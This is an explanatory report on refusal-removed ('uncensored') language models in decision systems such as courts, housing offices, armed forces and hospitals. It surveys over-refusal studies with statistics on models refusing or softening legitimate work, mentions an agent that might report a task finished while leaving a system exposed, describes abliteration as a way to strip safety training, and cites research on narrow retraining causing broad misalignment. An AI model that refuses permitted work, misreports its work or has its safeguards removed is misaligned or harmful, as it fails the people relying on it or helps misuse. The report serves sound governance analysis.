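# Uncensored AI models in high-stakes decisions, and how to govern them

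## What is an uncensored model, and what is a decision system?

An uncensored model is a language model that an organisation uses with its refusals, content filters or both removed or much reduced. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Providers, the companies that develop and supply these models, normally train them to refuse certain requests. In a refusal, the model declines a task because it treats the content or purpose as unacceptable, so a reply that it cannot open a file is not a refusal. Sometimes a model does the task but adds a disclaimer, which is a warning or moral comment that the user did not request.

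Much of the writing on uncensored models is about crime. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes them by the harm they can produce, such as malware and scams. That description suits a study of cybercrime, but it leaves out lawful users. Courts, armed forces and social services routinely handle material about violence, weapons and sexual abuse, and a model that refuses to process it hinders their work. Refusing a legitimate request is called over-refusal. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a model in its own work, may reasonably look for a model that does this less often.

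How the deployer uses the text matters at least as much as the text itself. A summary of a witness statement may inform a bail decision, and a summary of a medical letter may determine who gets a flat. A decision system is the model together with the software, people and rules that turn its output into a decision about someone or something. It is easy to confuse what text the model will produce, how fairly it decides, and what its output is allowed to trigger. Removing refusals changes what text the model will produce, by design. The effect on fairness is unknown until someone measures it. Removing refusals does not change what the output is allowed to trigger, which depends on the permissions and procedures people set up around the model.

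### Where a limit can sit

When a chatbot turns a request down, the user sees one message, but that message can come from several places.

The deepest restriction on a model is safety training. After the model has learned from general text, the provider trains it further on human ratings or examples of preferred answers until it declines certain kinds of requests. This changes the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so any copy of the parameters includes the effects of the training.

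The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the provider or the deployer puts before every conversation. It can set limits, such as an instruction not to discuss pending lawsuits. A deployer can rewrite its own system prompt in a minute, but this will not reliably undo the effects of safety training.

A runtime filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers while the model is in use, and can block answers the model would have given. In a study of how chatbots moderate content, Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) found that the web interfaces consistently applied more restrictive moderation. Some of the caution that users attribute to the model therefore probably comes from the product around it.

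Other limits are set by usage policies and contracts that forbid certain uses. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a customer who breaks these terms. Such terms are also becoming more common for open-weight models, whose trained parameters other people can download, run and alter. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, found that licences for open use account for a falling share of downloads, and that licences with acceptable-use policies are mostly taking their place. Such a licence cannot prevent forbidden uses by itself, because the provider cannot see a model that runs on somebody else's machine.

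The last step is human review, in which a person reads the output before anyone relies on it. A reviewer can in principle catch a polite but wrong summary that a filter for offensive content will let through, but may not in practice.

Which of these layers an organisation gets depends on how it obtains the model. An organisation that uses a model through the provider's service gets the safety training, the provider's filters and the contract. If it downloads an open-weight model instead, it still gets the safety training, which is part of the model's parameters, but not any filters that run on the provider's servers. It has then lost a layer, perhaps without noticing, even though nobody has "uncensored" the model.

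### Four different things under one name

From the word "uncensored" alone, a buyer cannot tell which layer is missing. At least four cases go under it.

Some models were never trained to refuse requests. After general training, a model just continues text, and a developer can then train it to follow instructions without training it to decline any.

Another kind is an open-weight model that has undergone refusal removal, of which abliteration is one common form. Refusal removal changes the model's parameters so that the internal signal that refusing depends on no longer has its effect. Most of the alarm about uncensored models, and most efforts to count them, concern this kind. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the most detailed survey so far, uses "uncensoring" only for techniques that act on refusals in the weights, so its definition excludes external filters.

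Providers also make low-refusal versions themselves. In June 2025, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced its Claude Gov models for American national security customers and listed as one advantage that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". OpenAI has done something similar for security researchers, who need to attack software to find its flaws. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* described a model with "high compliance" for authorised research, available only to approved users. Its successor followed in November. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement, the company trained this model to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that a small number of approved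 customers would get it first. "Uncensored" is a slightly loose term for these models, since they presumably still refuse many requests outside the customer's field, and the provider still controls their other limits and chooses who can use them.

The remaining case is a standard model with its runtime filters off. Its parameters are unchanged, so it still refuses what it was trained to refuse, but no separate program checks its inputs or outputs. A court that got its provider to switch off the filters could find that the model still refuses to summarise the testimony in a rape trial.

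Customers can also buy a model that has had its refusals removed but still has some limits, whether those limits are in the model itself or outside it. *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (蕃新聞, 2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site, described a start-up named Abliteration that removed the built-in refusals from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. The start-up's models still will not produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm.

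The label also covers a wide range of behaviour. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts, and counted an answer as compliant if it gave at least part of what the prompt asked for. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. So even the "uncensored" models failed to comply about one time in five, though garbled output counted as a failure. The sample is small, and newer results are more extreme. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, without its safety restrictions, complied with every harmful request. A court or a welfare office would want to know how much of its lawful work a model completes, which these tests don't measure because they used only requests that a model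 ought to refuse.

### How common they are, and how easy to get

Nobody keeps a register of uncensored models. Researchers and journalists count what they can find, mostly on Hugging Face, and their totals depend heavily on what they look for. They usually count repositories, which are folders on the site that generally hold one model each.

| Who counted | What the count covers | Up to | Total |
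|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Repositories with words such as "uncensored" in the name, tags or description | September 2025 | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models that a machine-learning system picked out, starting from a small set of known ones | 2025 | about 11,000 |
| 10a Labs | All repositories connected with the removal of safeguards, copies included | March 2026 | 12,360 |
| 10a Labs | Original uncensored models only | March 2026 | 3,471 |
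| Stokel-Walker | Models with tags such as "uncensored" | July 2026 | more than 6,500 |

Copies explain much of the spread. Of the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs found, 8,164 hold compressed versions of someone else's uncensored model, made to run on an ordinary computer. The counts have other weaknesses. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which probably brought in some models that nobody had uncensored. 10a Labs had a language model do the sorting in a single pass and did not check the results against human judgement. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of a few thousand distinct models, with two or three copies of each.

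The 8,608 models made up less than half of one per cent of the more than two million on Hugging Face when Sokhansanj counted. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, not far above the 38.4 million of one popular standard model. Download counts can also overstate the number of users, because someone who runs a model on a newly rented machine each time may download it each time.

The supply of uncensored models is growing. 10a Labs estimates that people published about 89 original ones a month in the 22 months before late 2025. Then a tool appeared that automated most of the work of making them, and over the next four and a half months people published about 338 a month.

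Getting an uncensored model takes little skill. The Strategist's *Uncensored AI models pose an urgent risk to global security* (2025), an Australian commentary, argues that someone who cannot code can have one running at home within minutes, offline and with nobody able to monitor it. The piece is an alarmed call for action, but its practical claim fits the survey data. About 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs catalogued hold models of three to eight billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and consumer graphics cards.

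Taking a model down does little to reduce its availability, because copies stay up under other accounts and on other sites. Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model can lack refusals without being designed for either purpose. Stokel-Walker found that the site had removed one model marketed for offensive hacking, but several with similar descriptions remained.

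People who do not want to run an uncensored model at home can rent one online. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 offered by a large general marketplace that resells access to models. But specialist sellers, including Abliteration, advertise openly, and The Strategist noted in May 2025 that a simple web search would find such sellers.

It is much less clear how many of these models end up in decision systems. 10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. General chatbots made up 37%, and document-processing tools, which come closest to office work, made up 16%. But a ministry or court that runs such a model inside its own network has no reason to publish the code, and none of these counts would include it.

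### From an answer to an action

A hypothetical city housing office receives about 1,000 applications a month for 100 flats. Each file contains a form and a personal statement, often with letters from a doctor, the police or a shelter. Roughly one file in ten describes violence or abuse, such as a husband's beatings, a threat with a knife, or a relative who molested a child. These statements are graphic because applicants have to show that they are in danger, which the city's rules weigh heavily.

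The office uses a model to write a half-page summary of each file and rank the files by urgency under the city's rules. Caseworkers then go down the list and make offers. The current model, a standard one, declines to process some files that describe abuse, so the office is considering an open-weight model with refusals removed, which it would run on its own servers.

The model produces text and a number. The text becomes a recommendation when the software ranks a file fortieth and marks it "offer", and the recommendation becomes an action when a letter goes out and the flat is no longer available. The amount of human involvement in these steps varies widely. A caseworker may read the whole file and use the summary as an index to it, while a busier one may read only the summary. If the screen shows only the top 150 files, the other 850 households have in effect been turned down without anyone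 looking at their files, although on paper a person makes every decision. The office could also let the software send offers unless a caseworker objects within two days, or send them with no such pause. The same model could produce the same text in all five arrangements, but a bad summary would have very different consequences.

When the model refuses to score a file, the same software has to handle the missing score. It could send the file to a caseworker. If the programmer never planned for refusals, it might treat the missing score as zero, which would move the woman whose husband threatened her with a knife to the bottom of the list. Removing the refusals would fix this, but so would one line of code that sends unscored files to a person.

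The office can control the software's power to act separately from its choice of model. If the software has no access to the outgoing post, no letter leaves without a caseworker, whatever the model writes.

### Single answers and patterns of decisions

Safety training and runtime filters are content safeguards, which work on one answer at a time. A filter can check a summary for slurs, threats or sexual content and pass or block it. But checking for fairness between groups requires comparing many decisions.

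Suppose that 400 of the month's 1,000 applicants needed an interpreter and 600 did not, and that the 100 highest places went to 28 applicants who needed one and 72 who did not. The selection rates are 7% and 12%. The demographic parity difference, which is the gap between the highest and lowest group selection rates, is five percentage points. All 1,000 summaries might be courteous and contain nothing a filter would flag, so the office would need the totals to notice the gap. The gap does not prove that the ranking is unfair, since a larger share of the 600 may have been in danger. To find out, the office would have to compare applicants with similar needs.

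Tests of what a model will say are a poor guide to how it will affect decisions, even when the tests are about bias. In the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, compliance rose least after modification on prompts that invited stereotypes, where it was already fairly high. But the test measured whether a model would write something prejudiced on request, which no caseworker at the housing office is going to ask for. To learn whether a change of model had made its list less fair, the office would have to run the same applications through both models and compare the rankings group by group.

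## How much legitimate work do refusals block?

Hardly any studies have measured how often models refuse requests in ordinary work. Researchers have mostly collected requests they expected models to refuse, from courts, armies, hospitals and security teams, and counted the refusals. The refusal rates range from 0% to 99.4%, partly because the models differ and partly because the requests do, so a rate means little unless the reader knows how the researchers chose the requests.

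### Criminal rulings

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs language models on its own computers, and its clerks and judges use them to draft translations and summaries. The staff know the court's languages, so they can check a draft against the original. But criminal cases describe rapes and assaults in detail, and the models sometimes refuse such passages or attach a warning. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, one of whom works at the court, built a test to measure how often this happens (*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, 2026).

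They collected more than 15,000 rulings of the court's criminal division and kept the 648 long paragraphs that contained at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms. They then used three language models to compare these paragraphs in pairs for the severity of the harm described, and kept the 100 most severe. Of these, 89 contained sexual content or concerned minors, and 11 described physical violence. The researchers selected paragraphs by severity rather than by refusals so that the test would not depend on what any one model refuses.

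All 100 passages were in German or French, so a model with weak safeguards translated them to produce German, French, Italian and English versions of each. The researchers then varied the task and the languages of the passage, instruction and answer, which gave 5,200 prompts. Five open-weight models answered each prompt three times. Three other language models decided by majority vote whether each answer was a refusal or contained a disclaimer.

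| Model | Summaries refused | Translations refused | Summaries with a disclaimer | Translations with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

A court that compared models only by their refusals might choose Gemma 4, which added a warning to more than a quarter of its translations of such passages. Qwen3 neither refused nor added warnings. A court free to choose its model could therefore avoid both problems by using Qwen3 unaltered, provided that Qwen3 also handles Swiss legal language well. The researchers did not compare the models on that.

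These rates are for the worst passages the court publishes. Refusals and disclaimers became rare beyond roughly the 100 most severe of the 648 paragraphs, and Wuhrmann and colleagues warn against treating their figures as failure rates in daily use. They also report that court staff routinely run into refusals and disclaimers, but give no count. Perhaps this is because the case files that staff work with are more graphic than the published rulings.

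About 27% of the variation in the results came from the same model answering the same prompt differently on different attempts. More prompts drew a refusal or disclaimer on only one attempt out of three (8.2%) than on all three (6.0%). So a clerk can often get past a refusal by asking again, but software that makes only one attempt can't.

Social workers who summarise child protection case files handle much the same material, although the researchers tested only court rulings.

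### Warnings and softened summaries

Disclaimers can cause problems even when the model does the work. In one of the study's examples, a model begins its summary by stating that the passage describes "a horrific act of sexual abuse". In a criminal appeal, the judges may have to decide whether the act happened and what it amounts to in law. A clerk can delete the sentence, but only after reading it. Wuhrmann and colleagues note that staff may perceive such comments as attempts to influence how they assess the case.

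Llama also added disclaimers at different rates depending on the language, to 11.7% of its translations into German and 4.5% of those into Italian. A German-speaking judge would see more than twice as many warnings as an Italian-speaking colleague reading about the same crimes.

A softened summary is harder to notice than a refusal. The model does the task but omits explicit details or replaces them with vague words, and in criminal law such a detail may determine which offence a person committed. The study's judging models flagged 12.3% of Llama's summaries as softened, and 3.7% after refusal removal. This evidence is weak because the judging models agreed only moderately about what counts as softening, the comparison relied on one of them, and the two versions of Llama wrote summaries of different lengths. But when the researchers read some of the summaries themselves, they found that the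 standard model sometimes omitted crucial details of an offence that the altered model kept. Refusal removal therefore probably reduces softening, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

In the hypothetical housing office, about 100 files a month describe violence or abuse. If the office's model treated them as Llama treated the Swiss passages, it would refuse about seven and soften its summaries of about twelve. Both numbers are probably too high, because most files would be less graphic than the Swiss passages. A caseworker who sees a refusal can read the file, but a softened summary looks like any other. A household could move down the list because the model described a threat with a knife as "a conflict at home".

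### The language of the request

Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but 1.9% into German, although the passages described the same events. GPT-OSS refused most often when translating into Italian. Wuhrmann and colleagues think developers apply safety training unevenly across languages, so each model has its own weak spots.

Both models that refused often were more likely to refuse when the instruction was in the language of the disturbing passage instead of the language of the answer. The odds of a refusal were 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS. The passage and the task stayed the same in this comparison, so the language of the instruction must have made the difference.

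Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, asked more generally whether safety training reduces models' helpfulness more in some languages than in others. They paired each of four open-weight models with a version altered to remove refusals. Both versions answered 300 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Another language model then picked the more helpful answer. The researchers measured the loss of helpfulness in each language as the share of these comparisons that the altered version won.

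For Gemma 3, this share was on average 19.3 percentage points higher in the other five languages than in English. For Qwen2.5 it was 10.9 points higher, and for Llama 3.3 only 0.6 points higher, but for Qwen3 it was 10.3 points lower. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the share is consistently higher for people who do not use English, which is too strong when only two of the four models clearly fit. They attribute the Qwen3 result to safeguards that fail to engage outside English. Their counts of unsafe answers only weakly support this explanation, since Qwen3 answered unsafely on 6.7% of harmful prompts in English, 3.5% in Chinese and 10.2% in Korean.

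On two of the three sets of prompts, refusals explained little of the gap. The standard models answered, but their answers covered less and gave fewer practical steps and examples. Length accounted for part of the gap, which shrank by about 30% when the researchers compared only answers of similar length. On everyday, non-sensitive prompts, the gap fell to 6.2 points for Gemma 3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5, which suggests that safety training does most of this damage on prompts close to those a model would refuse.

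However, "cost" is a slightly misleading name for this measure. A 50% win rate for the altered version would mean that the two versions were equally helpful. Gemma 3's altered version won about 17.5% of comparisons in English and about 37% in the other languages, so the judge picked the standard version more often in all six languages, even on prompts designed to provoke needless refusals. An office that works in Korean may well lose more to safety training than one that works in English, but it would not necessarily gain by removing the refusals.

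### Soldiers' questions

Armed forces have a harder problem than courts, because soldiers ask models about weapons, attacks and terrorist tactics. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), US Army veterans wrote 221 questions without help from AI. The main writer had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The veterans aimed for questions that soldiers commonly ask but that a model might classify as unsafe.

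The researchers tested 31 public models and three military models from their own company, EdgeRunner AI. Among the public models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most questions, at 66.7%, and GPT-5 Nano the fewest, at 1.5%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 46.6%, Gemini 3 Flash 42.4% and GPT-5.2 4.2%. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% when it replied at once but only 16.6% when it reasoned first.

When models didn't answer a question, they usually refused outright. Some instead changed the subject or gave a generic reply, as MiniMax M2 did for 21.3% of the questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned nothing for 12.8%. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute these blank replies to runtime filters, which a provider could presumably switch off for a military customer.

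The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these percentages do not show how often models would answer a soldier's everyday questions. They also vary a lot with the questions used. The researchers had language models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions. DeepSeek R1 answered 86.7% of these, and GPT-OSS 20B answered 20.7%, up from its 3.0% on the originals. The models ranked in much the same order on both sets, so the comparison between models is more trustworthy than any single rate.

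The veterans' questions are not public, so outsiders can't easily judge how ordinary they are. EdgeRunner AI also has an interest in the outcome, because it builds military models and the paper concludes that armed forces need models designed for military work from the start.

Two models appear in both the Swiss and the military study. Qwen3 32B refused none of the Swiss passages but 64.6% of the veterans' questions. GPT-OSS 20B refused 7.0% of the Swiss translations and 14.7% of the summaries, but 97.0% of the veterans' questions. A low refusal rate in one profession therefore doesn't reliably predict a low rate in another. The rates probably differ because a clerk asks the model to rework a text the court already has, while a soldier asks for knowledge that could help someone do harm. Providers have more reason to train models to refuse the soldier's request.

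### Medicine

Most models now refuse very few medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 open medical questions to four proprietary models in each of nine languages, and their overall refusal rates ranged from zero to 0.44%. The highest rate for a single language was 2.0%, for GPT-4o in Zulu. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), 18 of 20 models refused none of 610 mental health conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused ten (1.6%), mostly questions about psychiatric drugs and requests in a clinician's voice about a patient's care. Some of these refusals affect the professionals who have the best reason to ask.

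Refusals are more common when a model controls equipment. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) covers 72 models that give orders to a robot in health care. On average, the models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, though most refused less than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

The most extreme refusal rates come from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 as its most capable public model. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested it on eight sets of medical questions. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 20.0% of questions about research abstracts and 41.5% of questions about images of diseased tissue. One set had 1,122 rare-disease cases, each a list of symptoms with a request for the ten most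 likely diagnoses. Fable 5 refused 99.4% of these, while the three comparison models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, refused none. Many of the refused cases were severe inherited disorders of metabolism in children, which have no obvious connection with weapons.

When Fable 5 did answer, it was generally at least as accurate as the other three models. On the licensing-style questions, 96.6% of its answers were correct. Counting refusals as errors lowers its score to 79.7%, the lowest of the four. A hospital that compared models only by such scores would mistake Fable 5's refusals for wrong answers.

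The block probably came from a runtime filter rather than the model's training. For every refused rare-disease case, the system returned an empty reply, apparently before the model had written anything. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch, because it had found in tests that the model could give significant help to someone who wanted to make a biological weapon. In Anthropic's own products, a blocked question goes to an older model, so the user still gets a reply. Okonkwo and colleagues, who connected their own software to the model, saw no sign of such a handover in any of 1,945 refusals, so an organisation that built a decision system this way would have received no reply to a blocked question.

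### Computer security

The closest thing to a count of refusals in real work comes from a competition in which American students defend live computer networks against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that the defenders made to language models. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and generic answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests to help make a system harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but none of the requests to read through logs.

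Vocabulary seems to explain part of this. The three models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of other requests. Defenders who study an attack can hardly avoid those words. The comparison is rough because requests with such words may also have involved more sensitive tasks. The models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the difficulty remains that attackers and defenders ask about the same things.

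Campbell and colleagues also point out that a person can rephrase a refused request or do the job by hand. When an autonomous agent refuses part of a task, there may be nobody to do either, and the agent might leave a system exposed while reporting that it has finished.

### Do newer models refuse less?

Current models mostly don't refuse to work with disturbing text that an institution already holds. Wuhrmann and colleagues describe refusal on their Swiss passages as largely solved in current models, and they plan a harder set. Refusal rates for ordinary medical questions have also fallen, from 0.44% for GPT-4o to 0.06% for GPT-5.4 in *HealMed*.

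There is no such trend for knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. GPT-4.1 answered 12.5% of the veterans' questions and the newer GPT-5.2 only 4.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash both answered 42.4%. Fable 5 refused far more medical questions than the Claude models before it. This makes some sense, because a more capable model can give more dangerous help, and its provider may start with strict filters and loosen them later.

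In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that a change had cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Everyday questions about symptoms and lab results now get through much more often, though Constantin reported that work on virology and toxicology remains restricted. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer security-related interventions per session from September. One company founder told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The figures of Okonkwo and colleagues predate these changes. If an organisation tests a model in its launch month, its results may soon be out of date because the provider has changed the filter.

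### What it costs to get an answer

The easiest remedy is to tell the model where it is being used. Wuhrmann and colleagues tested several system prompts on Llama with 500 of their 5,200 prompts, half of which had earlier drawn a refusal or disclaimer. A one-sentence system prompt identifying the model as an assistant at the court halved the refusals. A much longer one, explaining the court's work and explicitly permitting the model to reproduce disturbing material, mainly reduced disclaimers and reduced refusals only moderately. They ran each system prompt once on one model, so the result needs repeating.

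It does fit a finding from the security competition, where models refused 21.8% of requests in which defenders stated that they had permission, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statement from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect that the models have learned to associate claims of permission with attempts to trick them. Honest users therefore gain little by stating that they have permission, and an organisation would do better to establish a user's authority through accounts and access rights than through the text of the request.

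Rewording a request helps even less when a separate filter blocks it. Okonkwo and colleagues repeated the refused rare-disease cases with a plainer request that did not mention a clinical role, and Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of them.

Refusal removal is more thorough. In the Swiss study, it cut Llama's refusals on the court passages from 6.8% to zero and its disclaimers from 7.9% to 5.1%, while translation quality fell by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. But it also raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a separate test, from 14.5% to 55.5%. For another altered version of the same model, which anyone can download, the share was 82.5%. How much this matters to a court depends on who can use the model. Wuhrmann and colleagues did not release their version, which they describe as being for use on the court's own machines, behind access controls.

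The military study gives a better idea of how the price rises, because FitzGerald and colleagues altered one of their models, EdgeRunner 20B, to many different degrees. These are some of the results, with the changes relative to the original model's scores:

| Version of EdgeRunner 20B | Veterans' questions answered | Average change on other military tasks | Average change on general tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
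| Original | 3.0% | – | – |
| Moderately altered | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| More strongly altered | 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% |
| Highest answer rate | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| Most strongly altered | 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

Raising the answer rate by 66.5 percentage points lowered scores on other military tasks by an average of 2%. Getting the model to answer the last few questions caused larger losses, and past a certain point it answered fewer questions again. The losses also varied by task. In the version with the highest answer rate, scores fell by 24% on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft and by 8.1% on one set of questions for combat medics. The researchers read some of the new errors and found no pattern except that the model's reasoning was wrong more often. The loss could therefore be larger than 2% on the one task a unit cares about.

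A different starting model can achieve nearly as much. EdgeRunner Medium, which the company made by training Mistral Small 3.2 further, answered 63.7% of the veterans' questions, apparently without any refusal removal. Unmodified DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7%. These results and Qwen3's clean record on the Swiss passages suggest that an organisation should try several standard models on its own documents before altering one.

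Removing refusals also lowered the models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, including ones about health and law. The altered Llama scored 7.1 points lower than the original, while its other general scores moved by less than one point. The moderately altered EdgeRunner model lost 13%, far more than on any other general test. The alteration evidently changed some of what the models present as true, as well as their willingness to answer.

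## What else changes in a model's judgement when its refusals are removed?

A caseworker often has to decide before anyone can know the right answer. A model that helps with such decisions has its own leanings, such as how readily it predicts a good outcome and how much doubt it expresses. Ordinary tests of ability don't measure these leanings, so removing a model's refusals might change them even if its scores stay the same. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), removing refusals changed six models' general-knowledge scores by at most 2.1 percentage points. But the four models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) generally did worse on difficult, harmless problems afterwards.

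### 21,600 guesses about shares

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looks directly for a change in judgement. Fafuła runs a non-commercial simulator of an investment fund on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, in which language models play the staff. Four analysts write briefs on a company, eight experts argue for and against it in pairs, and a research director predicts whether its share price will rise or fall. Fafuła kept the briefs and debates fixed and changed only the model that played the director, so every model read the same text.

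He took one model from each of two open-weight families, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and compared the developer's original with a version whose refusals one outside supplier had removed. Each of the four models judged 60 shares five times for each of 18 weeks between March and July 2026, which makes 5,400 judgements per model and 21,600 in all. With each judgement, the model also had to rate its confidence from 0 to 1, list the main risks and write one sentence arguing against its own decision.

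Fafuła chose this task because a share's movement over one week is close to a coin flip. No model can do well through ability, so a steady difference between two models probably reflects a difference in leaning. Six sensitive questions served as a check that the alteration had worked. The original models nearly always refused them, while the altered versions refused at most 17% of the time. The share task gave the models nothing to refuse, and none of them refused a single call, so Fafuła counts every difference there as a side effect of the alteration.

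| Change from original to altered version | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls that were "up" | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the sentence against its own decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of that sentence | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Words such as "although" per 100 words | 0.79 to 2.18 | 1.29 to 2.28 |

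The altered models chose "up" more often than the originals in both falling and rising weeks. The Warsaw index of large companies rose 15.4% over the period, but that can't explain the difference, because both versions were tested on the same market.

Stated confidence moved in opposite directions. Gemma's average confidence hardly fell, but the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. An office that sent every such case to a person would have nearly doubled its reviewers' work by switching to the altered model, although the cases were no harder. The altered Gemma was no less consistent than the original, and all four models made the same decision on all five attempts in 91% to 95% of cases.

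No model showed any forecasting skill. For large companies, the altered Gemma's calls gained an average of 0.57% in weeks when the market rose and lost 0.61% in weeks when it fell, while the original's stayed close to zero in both. A deployer that judged the altered model on a few months with twice as many rising weeks as falling ones could easily have concluded that it was the better forecaster.

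### Which predictions held

Fafuła had preregistered three predictions, recording them before he collected the data so that he could not fit them to the results. He predicted that the altered models would choose "up" more often, and they did in both families.

He also predicted that the original models would state low confidence, defined as 0.45 or less, more often than the altered ones. This prediction failed because no version stated confidence that low in more than 0.2% of calls. He chose the 0.60 threshold after seeing the results, and at that threshold Gemma moved in the opposite direction to his prediction.

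The remaining prediction was that the altered models would use fewer words expressing doubt. Fafuła had promised to settle the list of words before the run but compiled it afterwards, so he treats the result as exploratory. The choice of words matters because counting concessions such as "although" and "despite" makes Gemma's total rise slightly, from 4.47 to 4.90 per 100 words, instead of falling.

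Fafuła's confirmed prediction is good evidence that these two altered models decide differently from their originals, but much weaker evidence that removing refusals makes models optimistic in general. He worked alone and tested one task in one language, using two model families and one supplier. The supplier has not fully published its method, so it may have changed more than the refusals. Fafuła also did not test a version with a random change of similar size, as the study of general-knowledge scores did, so the shift might come from any disturbance of the parameters and have little to do with refusals. Both families shifted in the same direction, but two random shifts would do so half the time. Fafuła suggests that the shift may be a broader tendency to be positive or agreeable. Nobody has repeated the experiment on bail reports or housing files, where more optimism might mean that a model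 underestimates danger.

It may also be slightly too strong to call the loss of hedging a "side effect" of removing refusals. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in some small models, the internal signal for declining questions they can't answer also carries apology and hedging. If safety refusals work similarly, removing them would also remove some caution. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models were small and the refusals were of a different kind.

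### An outdated file in the download

Fafuła had to discard his first results for the altered Gemma because its supplier had included an older chat template. This file, which comes with a downloaded model, turns the system prompt and the user's message into the exact text that the model reads. The older template put stray brackets around the system prompt and turned its line breaks into visible codes. There was no warning of the fault, and Fafuła found it by comparing how many tokens (the fragments of words that models read) the original and altered models had received for the same prompt. He then repeated all 5,400 calls with the original model's template.

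Fafuła's earlier pilot had a different flaw. It used compressed models to save memory, but different programs had compressed the original and the altered version. In the pilot, removing refusals appeared to eliminate low-confidence answers, but when he used uncompressed models, these answers became more common in Gemma after the removal. Compression is hard to avoid in practice, because most of the repositories that 10a Labs counted hold compressed copies.

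So an organisation that downloads an altered model should compare all its files with the original developer's. A difference isn't always harmful. The altered Qwen3 also came with a different template, but that template produced the same text as the original. To check whether a difference matters, the organisation has to give both versions the same request and compare the text each model receives. It should also compress both versions in the same way or leave both uncompressed.

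These checks catch accidental errors in the files around the model. The parameters are supposed to differ from the original model's, so the only way to find out what else a supplier did to them is to test the model's behaviour.

### When narrow retraining spreads

A larger body of research concerns a different alteration, retraining a model on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour. It began with a February 2025 preprint by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, later published as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions, 20% of its answers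 were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

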